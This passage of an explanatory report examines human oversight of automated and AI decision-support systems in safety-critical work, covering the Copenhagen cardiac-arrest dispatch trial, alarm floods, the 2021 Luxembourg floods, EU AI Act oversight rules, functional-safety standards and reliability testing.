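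Operators who take over suddenly also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The 12 minutes of warning that Honeywell reports from Port Arthur is shorter, although an operator already on shift would have some knowledge of the plant's state.

People also struggle to watch for rare faults. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

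If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person, its operator cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that. In one study that Bainbridge cited, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

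Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and plants have changed a great deal since then. A 2012 reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the same problems remained.

### Wrong advice and misleading silence

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the system has given no warning. The pipeline operators at Marshall made the first error when they accepted the analyst's diagnosis.

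Requiring a person to approve recommendations helps only when the system recommends the wrong thing. When it misses a problem, the reviewer has no recommendation to question. Catching these misses requires someone to watch the plant, the river or the patient regardless of what the software shows, and people do this kind of monitoring badly for long periods.

Reviewers can also err by ignoring correct warnings. A trial in Copenhagen shows how much of a model's ability can be lost this way.

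### AI alerts for emergency dispatchers

When someone's heart stops, the caller can best help by starting chest compressions, part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on explaining medical AI, notes that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR. The dispatcher therefore has to recognise a cardiac arrest from a short conversation with a frightened caller.

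Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Every second, it estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. If the probability crosses a threshold, the software shows an alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher can ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

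The trial ran for 16 months from September 2018. The researchers randomly divided 5,242 calls that the model had flagged. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the software recorded it without showing it. After removing false alerts and calls that did not qualify, such as those where CPR had already begun, they compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests:

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
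|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet across all 169,049 calls the software processed, the model's recall was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. In the group that saw the alerts, the model flagged arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them. Dispatchers in that group still missed 22 arrests while an alert was on the screen.

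The result does not rule out a benefit from the alerts. A simple calculation from the two recognition rates gives a plausible range for their effect, from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The researchers sized the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, which was impossible because dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 9.5% of the arrests.

The comparison may also understate the effect, because the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and so done better on calls where the alert was hidden.

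### Why dispatchers ignored correct alerts

The model's precision was 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for dispatchers, so more than four in five of its alerts were false. The alerts were even less useful than that figure suggests, because dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised nine in ten of the arrests the model had flagged, on average 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. For those arrests, an alert could only have sped up recognition.

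In Blomberg and colleagues' data, if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but also sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. Only about 3% of these disagreements between dispatcher and model involved a real arrest, so a dispatcher who overruled the model was usually right.

Even so, overruling it is not necessarily the best policy. Following every alert would have meant 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised, and would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. By the cost-loss rule, this is worthwhile if 28 unnecessary responses cost less than the harm prevented by recognising one more arrest. A dispatcher cannot work this out during a call, so the emergency service has to decide in advance, then either tell dispatchers to follow every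 alert or raise the model's threshold.

A smaller response might also have made the alerts more useful. Under the trial's protocol, the dispatcher could only send a full response or do nothing. Asking the caller one more question, for example, would take only a few seconds and could be justified even if few of the alerts were correct.

The software gave no reason for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. Showing the phrase that triggered an alert might have helped a dispatcher judge it, but reading the explanation would have taken some of the 20 seconds the model gained. The trial did not test the effect of explanations. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model needed to give fewer false alerts.

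The trial also could not show whether dispatchers who knew that the software was listening took the lack of an alert as reassurance. The model missed 15% of all cardiac arrests, or about 167, but the researchers randomised only calls that it had flagged.

### Evidence since the Copenhagen trial

Few researchers have repeated this kind of test. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, including the one in Copenhagen. In the other, Spangler and colleagues tested software that estimated the risk to less urgent patients when ambulances were in short supply. Dispatchers prioritised patients correctly in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it.

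This difference was barely significant, and Lee and colleagues rated the trial as having a high risk of bias. If the benefit is real, it may be partly because a dispatcher with several patients waiting for one ambulance has to rank them anyway, so following the software does not mean sending an extra vehicle.

In a control room, the number of alarms may affect people more than the quality of the advice. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) again used the simulated formaldehyde plant experiment, this time trying to predict from its logs which participants would fail to control a fault. The data covered 87 people and included how many alarms sounded, how many displays each person opened and how long each took to respond. The better of their models, a type of Bayesian network, predicted failures with 77.8% recall and 83.8% precision.

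The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by which of the three faults the person faced. How quickly people first reacted did not predict the result, so a fast reaction is a poor sign that an operator has understood the problem, at least in this simulator.

Most of the failures occurred during the alarm flood. Based on the study's estimated success rates, a rule that predicted failure for everyone in that scenario would have had about the same recall as the model, with a precision of about 65%. The behavioural data therefore mainly reduced false predictions of failure. Some of the data, such as the total number of alarms, were complete only at the end of the scenario, so a model that warned a supervisor in time to help would have less data.

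The study's two statistical models disagree about what helped people during the flood. The table shows the estimated chance of success:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

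The regression treats the four kinds of support as steps on one scale, so it tends to show a steady improvement even if there wasn't one. The network can show a rise followed by a fall. The last two groups, with only 21 people each, did not differ significantly in failures when compared directly. The evidence that ranking the alarms helped is stronger, because the first two groups differed significantly. The AI adviser produced clear improvements only on the two easier faults.

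### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

People may respond less to an alarm after earlier ones have proved false, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. This can happen because they reasonably judge that the alarm is usually wrong, or because they have developed a habit of dismissing it without looking. Only the habit is a failure of review, although both can have the same result.

One more false alarm should barely change how much someone trusts a system's warnings if they have long experience of it. If 10 of the last 20 warnings were real, another false one lowers the share from 50% to 48%. If someone has seen only two warnings and one was real, another false one lowers it from 50% to 33%. False alarms should therefore reduce trust most when a system is new.

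The Copenhagen trial is some indirect evidence that false alerts can do little harm. Although most alerts were false, dispatchers who saw them recognised at least as many arrests as those who did not, and the calculated range makes a fall of more than about 2 points unlikely. The whole dispatch centre received only about five alerts a day, so they could hardly have overwhelmed anyone. But the trial did not measure whether dispatchers were less likely to follow an alert after a false one, so it cannot rule out a cry-wolf effect.

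In the alarm-flood results, ranking the alarms reduced failures even though it did not significantly reduce the number of alarms. Participants may have struggled more because unimportant alarms hid the important ones than because earlier alarms had destroyed their trust. If so, better ranking could help even where engineers cannot reduce the number of false alarms.

Fear of false alarms can itself be dangerous if it leads an agency to wait until a disaster is almost certain.

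### Luxembourg, July 2021

In July 2021, floods in Luxembourg damaged more than 6,500 homes and cost over €145 million, making them the country's most expensive disaster on record. Forecasts had shown the danger a week earlier. Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Signals without action*, reconstructed what the authorities could see and when they acted:

| Time (UTC) | Forecasts and rivers | Official action |
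|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Some ensemble members predict more than 50 mm of rain | None |
| 11 July | Index of extreme rain reaches 0.8, a very strong signal | None |
| 13 July | Rivers begin to rise | Yellow warnings for rain and floods |
| 14 July, early hours | Flooding begins | – |
| 14 July, 07:00 | Rain continues | Orange rain warning |
| 14 July, 12:00 | Flooding continues | Orange flood alert for the south |
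| 14 July, about 17:20 | Several rivers are in flood | Red flood alert for the whole country |
| Midnight, 14–15 July | Rivers are still high | Crisis unit activated |

The index compares an ensemble forecast with the weather that the same model normally produces for that place and season. Luxembourg's procedures did not include it. For rain, they used a single forecast for one weather station, at Findel airport. A red warning required more than 80 millimetres in 24 hours or 45 in six, and the forecast stayed in the orange range. The station at Godbrange, about 12 kilometres away, recorded 105.8 millimetres in a day, a national record.

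Officials issued a red flood alert only when rivers had reached the alert level. This rule prevents almost all false alarms, but it means waiting until the probability of a flood is close to 100%. By the cost-loss rule, waiting that long makes sense only for a precaution that costs nearly as much as the damage it would avert. Moving cars or carrying valuables upstairs costs much less than that, so it makes sense to advise people to do so earlier.

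The European Flood Awareness System issued alerts for other rivers in the region from 10 July, but Luxembourg received only an informal notification, at 11:31 on 14 July, less than six hours before the worst impacts. Formal alerts required a catchment of at least 2,000 square kilometres and a signal that persisted from one forecast to the next.

The national weather service had the forecasts and could issue warnings, but it lacked the authority to activate the emergency plans. After a red alert, a separate crisis office would assess the situation, and the prime minister would decide whether to convene the crisis unit. The fire and rescue service sent local officials an informal text message on the afternoon of 14 July, but nobody sent a mass alert to the public's phones.

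Da Costa (2026), in *Why Do Disasters Still Happen, Despite Early Warnings?*, argues that this problem is common because forecasts are least certain when there is most time to act. He says that early action would have prevented much of the damage in Luxembourg. That is plausible, but a study of one flood cannot show how often an equally strong signal is followed by no serious flooding. The authorities would need to count those cases in past forecasts before setting a lower threshold.

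They could also set a different probability threshold for each action. A strong ensemble signal might justify putting crews on standby and telling residents to prepare, while an evacuation would require stronger evidence. Luxembourg replaced its phone-alert system in 2024, but the University of Reading's *How Luxembourg flood warnings went without action* says the structural features behind the failure remain largely unchanged.

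### When review helps

To catch a system's errors, a reviewer needs information that the software does not have. In Copenhagen, the model and the dispatcher worked from the same emergency call. Without seeing the alerts, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in the trial, all of which the model had flagged, but only 77.5% of all arrests. The two figures cover somewhat different calls, but they suggest that people and software often missed the same arrests. Lee and colleagues summarise a later study, which found that the model tended to miss arrests when callers gave misleading descriptions, said that the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. All of these could also mislead a dispatcher. A second witness or a video of the patient would provide a more independent check, as a separate gauge does in a plant.

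The review also has to finish while action is still possible. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If a power line will disconnect in 20 minutes and reducing its load takes 12, the operator has eight minutes to decide, so a ten-minute check would finish too late, however accurate it was. Bainbridge recommended reliable automatic action for failures that develop within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

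Operators need regular practice to stay skilled. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. They can't rehearse unforeseen faults, so training should also teach general ways of diagnosing problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to intervene.

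Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to act on what they find. In Luxembourg, that meant permission to act before the river reached the alert level. In a control room, it means being able to reject the software's advice or stop the process without first proving the software wrong.

A company can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by running simulator exercises in which the system gives some wrong recommendations and omits some warnings, then counting how many of these errors they catch. The company should not plant errors in the live system to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often, and they could then reject its correct advice.

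## What laws and standards require of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include some tools that utilities and emergency services use, but probably not an advisory tool in a chemical plant. General safety law still applies to such a plant, but most of the guidance on AI available to its managers is voluntary.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

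An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and emergency services.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Amendments in July 2026 excluded systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, quality control or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

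Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk AI systems used as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a system is high-risk only if its operator is officially designated a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The operator does not have to tell its supplier about this status and can instead write the high-risk requirements into the contract.

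The draft makes it hard to tell which advisory tools count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. It excludes software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads, although both tools look for signs of trouble and leave the decision to a person.

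The Commission argues that the outage warning is only one of several precautions and that a false warning does not cause an outage. This argument does not account for outages that the software misses. If operators come to rely on the software, they could respond later than they otherwise would have if it fails to warn them. The July amendments may strengthen this objection, because under them a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

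The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 July. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the draft acknowledges, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

For emergency services, Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders, sets their priorities or triages emergency patients, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest software would probably count as high-risk because it evaluates calls. The dispatcher makes the decision, but under the draft guidelines human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A damage map might also qualify if it is intended for deciding where rescue crews go first, but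 a general flood forecast probably would not.

### Whether the Act covers a chemical plant

If a European company installed the AI adviser from the formaldehyde experiment in a real plant, the adviser could well meet the definition of a safety component, because it helps operators prevent dangerous conditions. But making formaldehyde is not one of the infrastructure services listed in Annex III.

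The product rule could apply if the adviser were a safety component of a product that needed outside certification, such as some pressure equipment. An adviser that reads data from the whole plant and recommends actions to a person is probably not part of such a product. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that the Act does not extend product laws to products they don't already cover. The adviser is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules. Leak-detection software on a crude-oil pipeline like Enbridge's would also fall outside the infrastructure list, which includes gas but not oil.

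The Act could apply to the plant's software if the company built it into a certified safety device, or if the plant also supplied heat to a town and had critical-entity status. Otherwise, the Act would not regulate advice to an operator whose mistake could cause an explosion, although it would regulate advice to an ambulance dispatcher.

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who work on safety at the energy company Equinor, make a similar criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025). They argue that the Act's idea of risk is mainly about threats to human and social values and may cover only a small part of the risk in critical industries.

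### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
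- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The supplier must build these measures into the system or specify what the user has to do. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule, which normally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, covers certain biometric identification systems but not decisions to shut down a reactor or evacuate a town.

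Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Operators who know about automation bias may still accept wrong advice. Using the stop button on a flood-forecasting system leaves people without warnings unless another forecast is available.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Suppliers must state the accuracy they have measured and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A buyer could use this information to ask, for example, whether the supplier tested the software with failed sensors.

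These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

Annex III systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A public ambulance service that already uses AI to assess calls could have almost four more years to comply, while a private utility might never have to if it left its software largely unchanged.

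### Functional-safety standards and AI

Functional-safety standards base their requirements on the hazard, whether or not the equipment uses AI. Under IEC 61511, a company works out how much each layer of protection must reduce the risk, then assigns each safety instrumented function an integrity level from 1 to 4. An AI adviser that shares sensors with the control system cannot count as an independent layer, so the safety instrumented system must still work if the adviser, the operator or both are wrong.

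Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. BSI, Britain's standards body, says that existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published an overview but are still working on requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that considers three uses of AI:

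- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to close a valve;
- a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI;
- AI that helps engineers design a safety function.

An adviser would belong to the first group only if the company relied on the operator's response as a safety function. If the company claimed no risk reduction from the adviser, it would still have to ensure that bad advice could not defeat the other protection layers.

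A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to turn this overview into requirements. Its first part will cover the same three uses and work alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project summary from DIN, Germany's standards body. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

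### How much testing a reliability claim needs

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to work. If the probability of failure is *p* and the demands are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, a company needs enough successes to make such a run unlikely if the claim were false:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

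The table applies this formula to the four integrity levels:

| Integrity level | Failure probability must be below | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

One failure raises the number needed for level 2 from 299 to 473. If the developer then changes the model to fix the fault, the earlier successes came from a different model, so the count should start again.

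Engineers can estimate the reliability of a conventional safety function from failure records for its valves, relays and sensors. They have no such records for the parts of a neural network, so they depend more on testing the whole system. Real demands are too rare for this testing. If a plant's controls fail dangerously once every 11 years, one plant would take about 3,300 years to produce 299 demands, and 100 similar plants would take about 33 years. The company therefore needs a simulator, and the test results apply only to conditions like those simulated.

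In Alhazmi's language-model tests, the most successful models kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs. If the runs were independent, this supports a failure probability below about 7%. But the runs covered only 13 situations, each tested three times. If repeated runs of a situation always gave the same result, there would be only 13 independent tests, which support a failure probability below about 21%.

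Only five of the situations would have led to a shutdown under basic control. If those are the only real demands, the figure rises to about 45%. The tests are too few to rule out failure rates this high, but they don't show that the models actually fail this often.

The same calculation applies to human reviewers. To show that its operators miss fewer than 10% of wrong recommendations, a company would need them to catch the error in 29 varied simulator exercises in a row. One operator repeating the same exercise 29 times would show much less.

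### Guidance from security agencies and the weather organisation

CISA and its partner agencies published guidance in December 2025 that is more specific than the AI Act about industrial plants, but it is voluntary. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

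They also recommend checking whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic systems outside production, and only then to the working plant. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

The guidance directs companies to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, but it does not specify how many tests are enough. In its fictional example of maintenance software for a generator, the company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but requires only that false alarms be rare.

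The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is most concerned about who is responsible for weather warnings. Andrew Tupper, its chief of early warning services, said in Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026) that governments should designate the agency responsible for each type of warning and give it the best available technology. The WMO does not want unsupervised advice to reach the public, because people could get contradictory instructions from several apps during a cyclone. Tupper made these remarks in an interview, so they are not formal WMO rules.

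He also warned that AI is poor at recognising bad data. A forecaster who sees only the finished forecast may also miss it, so supervision has to cover the input measurements too.

### Treating AI as part of a safety barrier

Ringstad and colleagues propose applying the methods that oil and gas companies already use to prevent major accidents. Engineers draw a diagram with a dangerous event in the middle, the barriers that should prevent it on the left and those that limit the damage on the right. A barrier can be a piece of equipment or a task that operators perform.

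AI can itself be a barrier, for example if it shuts down equipment. It can also change how well another barrier works, by monitoring safety equipment for faults or helping an operator diagnose a problem during an alarm flood. In each case, the company would assess how the AI affects the barrier in its own plant, including staffing, training and responsibilities.

If operators fail to respond correctly in 10% of emergencies, and correct advice lowers this to 5% but wrong advice raises it to 55%, then advice that is wrong in one emergency in ten leaves the overall failure rate unchanged (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%). Advice that is wrong more often than that weakens the barrier. A laboratory score of 90% would not show this, because it does not measure how the advice affects the operator.

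Norwegian law already requires oil and gas companies to establish and maintain safety barriers, so they could assess AI as part of that duty. But Ringstad and colleagues describe only the basic elements of their approach and say that practical tools still need work. They do not test whether the approach leads to better decisions.

### Overrides, logs, training and failures

The AI Act and CISA's guidance deal with many of the same practical questions:

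| | AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, with the main duties starting in December 2027 | Voluntary |
| Overrides | Overseers must be able to reject or reverse an output and stop the system | Operators take part in critical decisions and control whether AI features are on |
| Logs | Suppliers keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months | Companies record times, inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs |
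| Training | Users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Staff keep their manual skills and practise checking AI output against other sensors or their own senses |
| System failure | Systems must resist faults as far as possible, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this | The plant returns to conventional automation or manual control when performance falls below a set threshold |

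Giving the software its own identity in the logs would help investigators tell whether a person or the software changed a setting. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to measure recall. In the earlier example of a hazard that occurs once every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, six months of logs would usually contain no real event. A company that wants to know how often its system misses hazards needs to keep its logs for years.

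The Act also requires suppliers to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries, and serious damage to property or the environment. Near misses would not normally count, although they are much more common than disasters and could reveal the same faults.

### Whether a person should approve every action

The case for requiring approval is strongest when there is time to check and the person has information that the software lacks, such as that a maintenance crew is standing beside the pump it is about to start. According to CISA and its partners, involving people in decisions also keeps them trained for emergencies. Approval makes it clearer who is responsible, which matters because, as Tupper noted, AI can't be taken to court.

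Requiring a person to approve the software's actions does not protect against hazards the software misses, and it can delay urgent actions or become a formality. In one of the *OperAItor* tests, a language model could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. If each proposal took two minutes to check, an operator would spend 40% of the emergency reviewing proposals. Ringstad and colleagues criticise current approaches for relying too heavily on people as the last barrier and for assuming that meaningful human control is always possible.

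A better rule would depend on what happens if nobody responds in time. When a reactor reaches a fixed limit, a safety instrumented system should stop it without human approval. Restarting a pipeline, switching off an alarm or raising a safety limit should require approval, because doing nothing is usually safer.

Even automatic shutdowns carry some risk, because each one leads to another startup, and the explosion at Texas City happened during a startup. A company that lets AI order shutdowns without approval therefore needs evidence that the AI orders them when it should and seldom does so unnecessarily.
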